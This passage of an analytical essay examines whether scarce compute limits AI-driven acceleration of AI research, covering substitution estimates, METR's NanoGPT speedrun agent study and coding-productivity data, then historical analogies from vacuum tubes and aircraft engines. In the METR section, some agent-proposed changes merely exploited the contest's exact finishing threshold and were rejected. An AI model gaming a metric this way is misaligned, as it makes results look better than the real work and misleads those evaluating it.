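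Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute. As the largest models grow, an experiment at a similar scale needs more compute too, so a laboratory with ten times the chips may be able to run no more such experiments than before. They therefore counted experiments near the scale of the largest models, dividing research compute by training compute. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as buyers do with something they can't replace. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

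The two results differ widely, and the data are too poor to choose between them. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute spending was one to three in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year was nine to one. If the true ratio never changed, using the wrong one would only shift the constant in the equation, which would do no harm, but nobody knows whether it changed.

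This assumption weakens the second estimate the most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-scale experiments is constant, so the data contain no variation in the input that matters. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation, but largely because training compute appears on both sides. In effect, the calculation measures how the number of employees responded to relative wages at a given level of training compute, and it shows almost no response. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

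They also point out that if the main version were correct, accounting for training compute should have left σ unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. That would be a strong argument against the main version if they had measured research compute separately. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so σ could have fallen whichever version is right.

The main estimate also depends on the choice of data and method. It drops to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when only data from 2020 onwards are used. Another way of calculating chip prices gives 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but only a value below 1 implies a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve with fixed compute. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements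 and salary websites. The most serious problem is that chips became cheaper, models larger and companies bigger over the same years, which makes the causes hard to separate with data from only four companies. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Because good data is lacking, people argue about what researchers could do with plenty of labour and few chips. The argument arose from a debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. Sceptics at Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing, where σ for labour and capital is about 0.7. If *a* is 0.5, that would limit the acceleration to about six times. Tom Davidson of Forethought replied in *Will compute bottlenecks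 prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would raise the limit to 32 times or more.

His main reason is that researchers can save compute by thinking harder, which has no equivalent in a factory. Eth and Davidson (2025) give examples in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* With abundant labour, a laboratory could check every experiment for bugs and design flaws before running it, watch each run and stop it as soon as the result was clear, and compare each result with everything already known. It could also move to work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks).

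Researchers could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4, it predicted some of the model's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If that works in general, a laboratory with enough compute for one full-size experiment can learn from a thousand small ones instead. However, OpenAI was predicting how well one training recipe would do at a larger scale, while researchers usually want to know which of two recipes would do better at that scale. That is harder to predict when the difference between them is small.

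Davidson also argues that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide because they measure what happens when a company gets more workers, not better ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. The estimates also mostly cover periods of about a year. Over longer periods σ tends to be nearer 1, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. AI systems that think quickly might reorganise research in weeks.

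Two of his arguments are weaker. He says that values of σ between 0.83 and 1 make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table above already shows a threefold difference when labour has grown a thousandfold. He also suggests, as an extreme example, that unlimited AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, replacing experiments altogether. But AI researchers themselves run on chips, and doing the arithmetic this way would take far more chips than running the network.

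A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* found a flaw that affects both sides. In the commenter's example, a company has today's chips and one slow employee, Bob. With a at 0.5 and σ at 0.7, the formula implies that even billions of superhuman researchers could make progress only six times as fast as Bob does. This result is absurd because labour is so scarce in Bob's company that a should be close to zero. The commenter thinks it would be an astonishing coincidence if labour and compute were evenly balanced now, given that compute has been growing much faster. If that growth has already made chips plentiful relative to researchers, more labour would help more than the usual examples suggest, but the high share of spending that goes on compute suggests the opposite.

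### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Davidson's most important argument is that research needs compute only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given capability on the same chips. Better algorithms therefore increase both the labour of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, even when the supply of chips is fixed.

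People who expect frontier-scale experiments to set the limit answer that the useful size of an experiment grows too. If the best models are as capable as a hypothetical GPT-12, researchers may learn very little from tests on something like GPT-3, however little compute those tests need. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, greater efficiency doesn't increase the number of useful experiments, because it makes the research runs and the largest models more powerful by the same factor. Extrapolating from small runs helps in this version only if researchers keep getting better at it. A fixed ability to learn from runs a thousandth of full size raises the number of experiments once but doesn't change σ.

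Davidson replies that if this argument were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the limit, in which σ is zero. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and part of the measured progress may be a result of scale itself, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

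Eth and Davidson concede that hardware growth has helped researchers improve algorithms. Each increase let them look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. A fixed stock of chips would end this, so Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Their best guess for fixed hardware is between 0.5 and 2, and a self-sustaining acceleration needs a return above 1.

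Ho and Whitfill get a lower figure. Measured as continuous growth rates, OpenAI's compute grew by about 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85. With compute weighted at two-thirds, research effort grew by about 1.15. Algorithmic efficiency grew by about 1.1, so the return, which is the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, was just under 1. If only labour increases from now on and σ is 1, the return falls to about 0.3, because labour makes up only a third of research effort. They also divide their other estimates, which are based on counts of published papers, by three, and all of them end up below 1. The calculation assumes that compute accounts for most of research effort, but it doesn't assume a ceiling. It leaves out Davidson's point that better algorithms allow more experiments.

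The history of particular algorithms offers some support to both sides. Josephson concluded that the most valuable ones took a lot of compute to find and confirm. A commenter on Josephson's article replied that what matters is whether small experiments can find improvements that work at large scale, even if the benefit is smaller at small scale. The commenter estimated that the first experiments on the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention each took about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly seven orders of magnitude less than a leading training run. Barnett's catalogue also includes many discoveries that took little compute, but researchers still need large tests to rule out ideas that are useful only at small scale. Labour can probably replace compute fairly well in finding candidates but much less well in confirming them. If so, no single σ describes all research.

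In a discussion of *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tamay Besiroglu observed that software has improved about as fast as hardware has grown, both before and after the rise of deep learning, and in other kinds of software too. The two rates should be similar if compute limits algorithmic progress, but their similarity doesn't show which caused which, and estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain for a close match to mean much.

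### Automated coding

AI systems that write code offer a partial test, because they have made one stage of the research cycle much faster in a short time. By Amdahl's law, the whole cycle should speed up by less than coding does. How much less, and why, could help show whether scarce compute is limiting research.

In *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 Interconnects article, the researcher Nathan Lambert predicted that better coding would not greatly accelerate AI progress. He described research as messy and dependent on studying data, building intuition and occasionally getting lucky. He also doubted that laboratories short of compute would give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI researchers. A commenter replied that the AI 2027 forecast, which Lambert was criticising, had expected only a fivefold acceleration from AI systems that could do all research engineering, and more once they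 surpassed people at research as a whole. The commenter expected about a threefold acceleration from the engineering alone.

Several measures of AI's contribution have since appeared. Cunningham and colleagues collect most of those below. Nearly all the measures come from the companies themselves or from people judging their own work.

| What rose | By how much | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
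| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude, to May 2026 | from low single digits to over 80% | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8 times | Anthropic |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff using Claude | about 4 times | the staff, in a survey by Anthropic |
| Productivity of technical workers using AI, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | the workers, in a survey by METR |
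| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running AI coders, in about six months to July 2026 | 100 times | OpenAI |

By contrast, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration of progress that it could attribute to AI. It reported this in a system card of September 2026, one of the documents in which it describes a new model's abilities and risks. This is also Anthropic's own judgement, and it does not rule out a smaller acceleration, such as 1.5 times.

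The production function shows that the gap between eight times the code and less than twice the progress is not strong support for the speed claim. Suppose that the fourfold productivity figure is accurate and amounts to four times as much labour with the same compute. With a at 0.5, output would rise 1.6 times if σ were 0.5, 2 times if it were 1 and 2.25 times if it were 2. With a at two-thirds, the figures are 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8. An acceleration of less than twofold is therefore compatible both with a hard ceiling and with labour replacing compute easily. The gap does suggest that labour's share of research effort is limited, but it provides almost no information about σ.

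OpenAI's hundredfold figure is less informative than it sounds, because a share can't exceed 100% and so the starting share was at most 1%. The figure does show that OpenAI thinks AI coders are worth chips that it could have used for something else. AI labour is also harder to separate from compute than human labour is, because AI researchers run on chips. A laboratory that adds AI labour without buying hardware therefore has less compute left for experiments.

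Results on research tasks are mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI show that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a score. The same models solve few complex debugging problems. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its model Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 had only matched people. Yet when Anthropic asked 18 of its staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffolding, four said yes.

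### Agents with plenty of chips

A July 2026 METR study comes closer to testing whether AI researchers are short of compute or of ideas. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR measures the value of an AI agent's work on such a problem by its expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget the agent would achieve more than people, and with a larger one it would achieve less. METR counts the agent's spending on chips as well as on running the model, which matters for research that depends on experiments.

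To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records, which had taken about 140 hours and reduced training time by 9.8% in total. METR combined this with an AI system's estimates for the other records and arrived at about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain, partly because it leaves out most of the time contestants spent thinking about ideas in general.

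METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, with continuous access to 32 H100s, and started them from the record of March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, which correspond to expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. At METR's estimate of human costs, $10,000 of human labour would have bought an improvement of about 4%.

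Experiments took 70% to 90% of the money in most runs, but METR thinks the agents wasted compute rather than being limited by it. Cheaper experiments would have lowered the bill without adding much to the total improvement, because the agents ran out of good things to try. GPT-5.5 tested about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to adopt, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected some that merely exploited the exact finishing threshold, such as stopping as soon as the model first reached the target accuracy.

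The human contestants had far less hardware. Both said they had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and that people commonly tested ideas on a single GPU. One contestant said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and a good idea was usually quick to implement.

This is the clearest evidence in the debate against a general form of the speed claim, but it comes from a problem on which one run takes less than two minutes, and compute is least likely to be a limit when experiments are that short. Progress at this scale can matter elsewhere, since the contest has produced at least one method, the Muon optimiser, that other developers later adopted widely, though someone still had to test it on larger models. The dollar figures also depend heavily on how much a 1% improvement costs people. If it costs $1,000, the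 horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also tested agents working alone, which provides little evidence about researchers who use them as assistants.

### The strength of the feedback loop

Even if coding tools have done little so far, they could do more as they improve, because better models help to build still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

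- the return to research;
- the gain in research effort from a more capable model;
- the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms.

If the product exceeds 1, each round of improvement is proportionally larger than the last.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score that grew out of work by Ho and colleagues. They set the first quantity to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the third to 6.5, based on the relation between training compute and the index. The second quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, so one extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

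To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no help at the start of this period and take the fourfold figure from Anthropic's survey for the end. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. They think fourfold is very probably too high. If the true figure is twofold, the gain is a little over 4% a point.

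However, the result is sensitive to the calculation's assumptions. It takes algorithmic progress to be threefold a year, the 2024 figure for text prediction. If progress is tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guessed in 2026, and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7% a point, which is below their estimate of 9% but still above 4%. They also expect the gain per point to grow, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points could therefore hide a recent rise. The calculation still shows that a real acceleration can be too weak to sustain itself.

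Compute affects the calculation indirectly. If a shortage of compute for experiments limits research, a more capable model adds less to research effort, which lowers the middle quantity just when better models would otherwise raise it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect some friction of this kind to slow any feedback eventually, but say nobody knows when, because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

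### Why more code has not meant much faster progress

A shortage of compute is one explanation for the gap between code and progress. If researchers can write eight times as many experiments but have chips to run only twice as many, most of the new experiments have to wait. At least four other explanations fit the same figures.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the gains are measured. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and AI systems may write more of them for the same task, or for tools that nobody would have bothered to build by hand. Self-reported productivity is also unreliable. METR advises great caution about both its own survey and Anthropic's, and one of its earlier experiments found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. If the true gain in research labour is nearer 1.5 than 4, little of the gap remains to be explained.

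Human review, the bottleneck that Anthropic reported, is another possible explanation. But the eightfold figure counts merged code, which has already passed whatever review the company requires. Review can therefore explain why the figure isn't higher, but it can explain slow progress after merging only if reviewing takes researchers away from more useful work, which is plausible but hasn't been measured.

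Delay must account for some of the gap. A tool that speeds up research in the spring affects a model that finishes training in the summer and is benchmarked later. Eth and Davidson treat training time as a limit separate from the amount of compute, and show that this limit need not be permanent. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long. But shortening the runs uses up some of the efficiency gains that would otherwise have improved the models.

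The remaining explanation is a shortage of good ideas. The NanoGPT study is direct evidence of this, since agents had more chips than they could use well and people said that coding took little of their time. If the same is true of larger research projects, AI systems have sped up coding when it was seldom the main constraint, and the gap would exist even with unlimited compute.

Coding agents, which are research tools, have improved greatly, but this has not yet produced a comparable improvement in algorithms. That gap is hard to reconcile with the view that better software tools of any kind would speed up progress considerably. It is consistent with the view that compute sets the limit, but supports it only weakly, because we would expect the same gap under the rival explanations.

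Experiments could separate these explanations. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute and with both. The answers would show which input is scarcer now, but they would not help much in estimating σ. Doubling labour multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. To measure σ, a company would have to give some teams ten or a hundred times the usual labour with the same chips. AI agents have made this affordable for the first time, at least for work that agents do well.

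## Vacuum tubes: a component replaced beneath its software

Experiments can test the speed claim, but the misdirection claim depends on historical cases. The vacuum tube is a well-documented case. Vacuum tubes dominated electronics for about forty years and made the first electronic computers possible, but by the early 1960s new computers no longer used them.

### Amplifier and switch

A vacuum tube is a sealed bulb with the air pumped out. In the triode, which Lee De Forest invented in 1906, a heater warms a metal surface called the cathode so that it gives off electrons. A positively charged plate attracts them, so a current flows across the gap. A wire mesh called the grid sits between the cathode and the plate. A slightly negative voltage on the grid repels some of the electrons and weakens the current, and a more negative one stops it.

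Small changes in the grid's voltage therefore cause large changes in the current, which is how a radio strengthens the faint signal from its aerial. If the voltage swings far enough to stop and restart the current, the same tube works as a switch. It switches in about a millionth of a second, thousands of times faster than a relay, which has to move a metal contact.

*The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) describes how ENIAC's designers built logic from these switches. A tube with extra grids passed a pulse only while a second voltage was positive, which gave the logical "and". Several tubes with a shared output gave "or". Two triodes connected so that only one could conduct at a time formed a flip-flop, which stores one of two states. A ring of ten flip-flops counted from 0 to 9.

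Radar was a link between radio and computing. J. Presper Eckert, ENIAC's chief engineer, used counters to time radar pulses before he used them for arithmetic. In a 1989 interview published in *From ENIAC to Everyone* (Randall, 2006), Eckert recalled buying ordinary tubes in lots of a thousand from whichever distributors could supply them. Computing adopted the tube, like the GPU, after sales in another market had paid for its development.

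### Seventeen thousand tubes at once

Every tube needs a hot cathode, so it uses power even when idle. Weik (1955), in *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, reports that ENIAC had 17,468 tubes and used 174 kilowatts, or about ten watts per tube. According to U.S. Army Ordnance's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961), engineers never solved the problem of heat, which shortened the tubes' lives.

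Failure was the more serious limit. If tubes fail at random after an average of L hours, a machine that needs all n of its tubes runs for an average of L/n hours between failures. Suppose that L is 1,000 hours. A radio with five tubes then fails every 200 hours, which its owner can put up with. A machine with 17,468 tubes fails every three and a half minutes. The University of Pennsylvania's *Proof that large vacuum-tube devices would work* says that this reasoning kept everyone from building machines with even hundreds of tubes before ENIAC. (British codebreakers had in fact done so by 1944, but in secret.)

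Eckert made the tubes last longer by running them below their rated voltage. He also designed the circuits so that a tube only had to be on or off. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert*, this meant that a tube could drift from its specification without causing an error. In 1955 ENIAC ran for an average of 5.6 hours between errors. Even if tubes caused all of those errors, L must have been about 98,000 hours, or 11 years.

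That was still a tight limit on long calculations. If failures are random, the chance of finishing a job of t hours without an error is e^(−t/5.6), which is 84% for one hour, 24% for eight hours and just over 1% for a full day. Using twice as many tubes of the same quality would have reduced the eight-hour chance to 6%. A memory of a million flip-flops, with one double triode each, would have used about ten megawatts and failed every six minutes.

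Eckert remembered ENIAC's record as much better than this, with a tube failing about every two days and repairs taking 15 minutes. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC* gives similar figures. But in 1955 the machine worked properly for only 113 of the 164 hours a week that its operators tried to use it, and U.S. Army Ordnance attributes 90% of interruptions to tubes. If that share applied in 1955, a tube would have stopped the machine about every six hours. The 90% may come from earlier years, and an error need not mean a dead tube, so both accounts could be right. Still, records from the time are better evidence than an inventor's memory four decades later.

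Other entries in *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* show that tubes were not always the weakest part.

| Computer | Tubes | Average run without an error |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 17,468 | 5.6 hours |
| EDVAC | 3,563 | 8 hours |
| Ferranti Mark I | 3,300 | 2 hours |
| Elecom-50 | 160 | 6 hours |

If equally good tubes had caused all the errors, EDVAC, which the army ordered as ENIAC's successor, would have run for 27 hours between errors, and the small Elecom-50 for 25 days. Something else, such as the memory or the input equipment, evidently limited how long smaller machines ran without an error.

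### Babbage and the missing component

Hooker uses tubes to complete her story of Babbage's analytical engine. The technology to build it, she writes, "only surfaced during WWII", when tubes from radio and radar provided the computing power to break the German Enigma code. The Enigma detail is wrong, because British codebreakers attacked that code mainly with bombes, electromechanical machines that used rotating drums and relays, though some later bombes also contained tubes. Their large tube machine, Colossus, started work in February 1944 with about 1,600 tubes and attacked the Lorenz cipher, which the German army used for high-level teleprinter messages. Hooker's broader point still holds, since codebreakers did turn radio components into a computing machine.

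Her date for the missing technology is a bigger problem, because a programmable machine doesn't need tubes. Konrad Zuse built one from telephone relays in Berlin in 1941. The Harvard Mark I of 1944, which Hooker calls a programmable calculator, was also electromechanical. Relays date from the 1830s, and telegraph companies used them while Babbage was alive. Babbage's trouble with precision was probably not decisive either. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section of one of his simpler engines, using parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could have made. Hooker also includes the stored program among the concepts engineers rediscovered, but Babbage planned to keep his programs on punched cards, outside the machine's memory.

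Tubes made computers faster. By Eckert's figures, the Mark I took 0.3 seconds to add two ten-digit numbers and ENIAC took 0.0002 seconds, making it 1,500 times as fast. But suitable tubes had existed for decades before ENIAC, and the flip-flop dates from 1918. Engineers avoided using tubes in large numbers because they feared failures, and the money came only with the war. Babbage's engine is therefore a fair example of Hooker's principle that an undertaking fails if any necessary thing is missing, but it does little to show that an idea can be held back by the lack of a component alone.

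A remark by Eckert supports her better. He told Randall that if ENIAC had failed at the first attempt, the failure might have discouraged such work for a long time. People would have concluded from the failure of one set of tubes that electronic computing didn't work.

### What outlived the tube

ENIAC's speed was little help on small jobs. In Weik's comparison, calculating the path of a shell that flew for 60 seconds took about 20 hours for a skilled person with a desk calculator, 15 minutes on a differential analyser (a mechanical calculating machine), and 30 seconds on ENIAC. But operators programmed ENIAC by moving cables and setting switches, so a new problem took weeks to set up and check. By Amdahl's law, faster tubes would have saved almost no time on a small new job, because most of the time went into setup.

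The remedy was the stored program, in which the machine keeps its instructions in memory as numbers, so a new program needs no new wiring. Eckert and John Mauchly, who had proposed ENIAC, developed the idea with the mathematician John von Neumann while planning EDVAC, and they later quarrelled over the credit. In 1948 engineers converted ENIAC to a simpler version of the stored program, in which operators set the instructions on banks of switches. The machine could no longer do several operations at once, but operators could change problems much faster. Nearly all computers since then have used stored programs.

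Monte Carlo simulation also began on tubes. It estimates an answer by following many randomly chosen cases, such as the paths of neutrons through a material, and counting the results. Stanislaw Ulam and von Neumann saw that an electronic computer made this practical, and ENIAC ran the first large calculations of the kind in 1948. In 1957 John Backus and his colleagues at IBM released FORTRAN for the IBM 704, a tube machine. FORTRAN let scientists write formulas, which a compiler translated into machine instructions. Frank Rosenblatt also simulated his perceptron on a 704 before building the version with motorised dials. Eckert said that "the concepts, not the hardware" survived from ENIAC, and none of these ideas depended on the tube itself.

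### From the IBM 709 to the 7090

A transistor does the same jobs as a tube but uses a small piece of semiconductor and needs no heated cathode. Two IBM scientific computers provide one of the clearest comparisons. Customers first installed the tube-based 709 in August 1958. The 7090, essentially the same design rebuilt with transistors, followed in December 1959 and was about six times as fast.

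Most of that gain came from faster memory, because most instructions had to wait for memory. Both computers stored data in magnetic cores, tiny rings that each hold one binary digit. Each use of core memory took 12 microseconds on the 709 and 2.18 on the 7090, which made the newer memory 5.5 times as fast. It was developed for Stretch, an IBM supercomputer, and it also relied on transistor circuits.

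Programs for the 709 ran on the 7090 with little or no change because the two machines executed nearly the same instructions. FORTRAN programs and the skills of their programmers also carried over. A 709 program specified an addition but not the kind of switch that performed it, so IBM could replace every tube without most programmers having to account for the change.

When IBM changed the instructions along with the component, some of its business customers resisted. The company intended its transistorised 7070 to replace two older tube machines, the 650 and the 705, but the 7070 could not run their programs directly, and few 705 owners wanted to switch. IBM therefore built another transistor computer, the 7080, that could run 705 programs, and introduced it in 1961. The 705 owners objected to rewriting their software rather than to transistors, so tooling inertia in this case came much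 more from the instruction set than from the component.

### Tube makers and the transistor

The transistor came from inside the tube business. Bell Labs, which invented it in December 1947, belonged to AT&T, which made tubes and used huge numbers of them in its telephone network. AT&T had good reason to want a smaller, cooler and longer-lasting component. It soon licensed the invention to others, and American tube makers such as RCA, General Electric and Philco began to produce transistors. Philco developed one of the first transistors fast enough for large computers. Newer semiconductor firms, among them Texas Instruments and Fairchild, later overtook the tube makers.

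The same companies kept improving tubes. According to U.S. Army Ordnance, ENIAC's operators tested tubes from 1950 and collected failure statistics. This led to better tubes, though getting enough of them remained difficult. As late as 1959, RCA introduced the Nuvistor, a very small tube in a metal case. Radio and television were a larger market for tube makers than computers were, and television sets used tubes into the 1970s.

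Transistors took about twelve years to replace tubes in computers, measured from the invention of the transistor to the 7090. Much of that time went into making transistors usable. A transistor computer at the University of Manchester, finished in 1955 with about 200 transistors, ran for about 90 minutes between faults. ENIAC, with 17,468 tubes, ran almost four times as long, so an engineer choosing tubes in 1955 had evidence for that choice. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, thinks this is typical, since the first version of a new technology nearly always has little practical use.

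### Whether tubes led anyone astray

The answers to the four questions for historical analogies give little support to the argument that engineers misdirected their effort in the 1940s and 1950s by perfecting vacuum tubes instead of working on semiconductors.

Heat and failures made it hard to put many more tubes into one machine, but computers could still improve a lot through better design. The army switched ENIAC off in October 1955 because EDVAC and ORDVAC, newer machines that also used tubes, cost far less to run. EDVAC had about a fifth as many tubes as ENIAC. Designers also saved tubes by using semiconductor diodes for some of the logic, and one air force computer had 18,000 diodes and only 1,050 tubes. The limit on size was partly a matter of money. From 1958 the American air-defence system SAGE used computers with tens of thousands of tubes each. Pairing the machines and replacing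 weak tubes early kept the service running.

No working alternative to the vacuum tube was known before the end of 1947. Julius Lilienfeld had patented a device similar to the transistor in the 1920s, but nobody had made a practical one. The demand for better switches led Bell Labs to try, which weakens one possible defense of the misdirection claim, that too few people tried.

The evidence that tubes took money and people away from transistors is also thin. The army did favour familiar parts. Its supervisor for ENIAC, Paul Gillon, insisted on proven tube counters when the engineers wanted to store numbers as sound pulses in mercury, a method that promised much more memory. But he also obtained a separate contract for EDVAC, which used the mercury memory. IBM's product managers were so slow to adopt transistors that the company's president, Thomas Watson Jr., set a date after which it would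 release no new tube-based products. This inertia did real but minor harm. The 709, a tube computer that IBM announced in 1957, was out of date 16 months after the first installation.

If vacuum tubes had held back something much better for years, replacing them should have produced a burst of progress. Korzekwa, who studies past technologies to form expectations about AI, finds that progress often speeds up after a major advance. He names computer hardware as an obvious exception because its long-run trend stayed smooth when the underlying technology changed. This is his impression, not a statistical result. A smooth trend could hide a delay of a few years, but it is hard to reconcile with a long one.

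Almost all the work done on tube computers carried over to transistor computers, except for tube manufacturing and the details of the circuits. Programmers could apply their years of experience on the 704 and 709 to the 7090. The case is good evidence that a component can limit the size and speed of researchers' machines, and therefore which calculations they can try. But programs depended on the instruction set rather than on the tubes, so engineers could replace the tubes without discarding the methods developed on tube machines.

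## Aircraft engines: steady improvement towards a limit

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in his essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI* from about 2020, likens AI research before deep learning to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the first engine with enough power for its weight to get an aeroplane off the ground. He concludes that present-day AI will change the world as much as aviation did, and that something else will eventually replace deep learning, because no modern aircraft engine "works at all like those of 1903 or even 1920". He also compares human-level intelligence to the Moon, which nobody could have reached by improving aeroplanes. Getting there took rockets, which depend on different principles, and he thinks nobody yet knows what their equivalent in AI would be.

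Brooks admits that he held these beliefs before he found an analogy to fit them, so the history illustrates his view but isn't his evidence for it. He also doesn't make the misdirection claim. A technology can be due for replacement without having kept anyone from working on its successor. A commenter on the essay objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas there are many useful things to build between today's AI and human-level AI. People might keep extending the wrong technology in order to build those things, or the things might turn out to be parts of the right one.

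The remark about engines is also too sweeping. Most small private aeroplanes still use four-stroke petrol engines, which work on the same cycle as the Wright brothers' engine of 1903. Jet engines replaced piston engines mainly in fast and large aircraft.

### Forty years of piston engines

In a piston engine, burning fuel pushes pistons along cylinders, and a crankshaft converts their motion into the rotation of a propeller. The table gives approximate figures for some well-known engines. The weights exclude radiators, which all but the last engine needed.

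| Engine | Year | Horsepower | Weight | Horsepower per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers | 1903 | 12 | 82 kg | 0.15 |
| Liberty L-12 | 1917 | 400 | 383 kg | 1.0 |
| Rolls-Royce Merlin III | 1939 | 1,030 | 624 kg | 1.7 |
| Rolls-Royce Merlin 66 | 1943 | 1,720 | 746 kg | 2.3 |
| Wright R-3350 | 1944 | 2,200 | 1,212 kg | 1.8 |

Power per kilogram rose about sevenfold between 1903 and 1917, but only a little more than doubled in the next 26 years. Engines were still improving, however. The later of the two Merlins produced two-thirds more power than the earlier one from cylinders of the same size.

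These gains made engines very complicated. According to NASA's *Engines and Innovation* (2023), designers first added cylinders for power. They then added superchargers, compressors that force extra air into the engine, to make up for the thin air at high altitude. The extra compression made cooling harder, so they added intercoolers. Better petrol, which came unexpectedly from research in the oil industry, allowed still more supercharging. The R-3350 engine, which powered the American B-29 bomber, leaked oil, overheated and caught fire in flight, and a B-29 prototype crashed in February 1943 because of its engines.

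Higher speeds also required disproportionately more power. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, and power is resistance times speed, so the power needed grows roughly with the cube. Flying at 500 miles per hour instead of 400 takes almost twice the power, even without counting the extra weight of a bigger engine. An Italian racing plane of 1934 needed two 12-cylinder engines to reach 440 miles per hour, as Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* recounts. A German aircraft raised the piston-engine record to 469 in 1939. Fifty years later, a heavily modified American fighter from the 1940s reached 528, only 13% faster. NASA's *A Wartime Necessity* (2024) is therefore nearly right that piston-engined aircraft were as fast by the Second World War as they would ever be.

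### Propeller tips and the speed of sound

The propeller had a limit of its own. The tip of a blade moves round with the shaft and forward with the aircraft at the same time. The two motions are at right angles, so

tip speed = √((πDn)² + v²)

where D is the propeller's diameter, n is the number of turns per second and v is the aircraft's speed. Take a 4-metre propeller turning 1,200 times a minute, or 20 times a second, on an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second (447 miles per hour). The rotation alone moves the tip at 251 metres per second, and the combined speed is about 321. In the cold air at high altitude, sound travels at about 295 metres per second, so the tip is moving 9% faster than sound.

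*Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of jet research at an American government laboratory, explains that near the speed of sound, air no longer behaves as if it were incompressible, and wings and propellers meet sharply higher drag and lose lift. This wastes more of the engine's power. A designer can slow the propeller, but it has to turn more and more slowly as the aircraft flies faster.

| Speed of aircraft | Most turns per minute before the tips reach 295 m/s |
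|---|---|
| 100 m/s | 1,325 |
| 200 m/s | 1,035 |
| 250 m/s | 748 |
| 280 m/s | 443 |

A slower propeller needs more blades, or wider ones, to use the same power. If an aircraft flew at 295 metres per second, even a propeller that didn't turn would be moving at the speed of sound.

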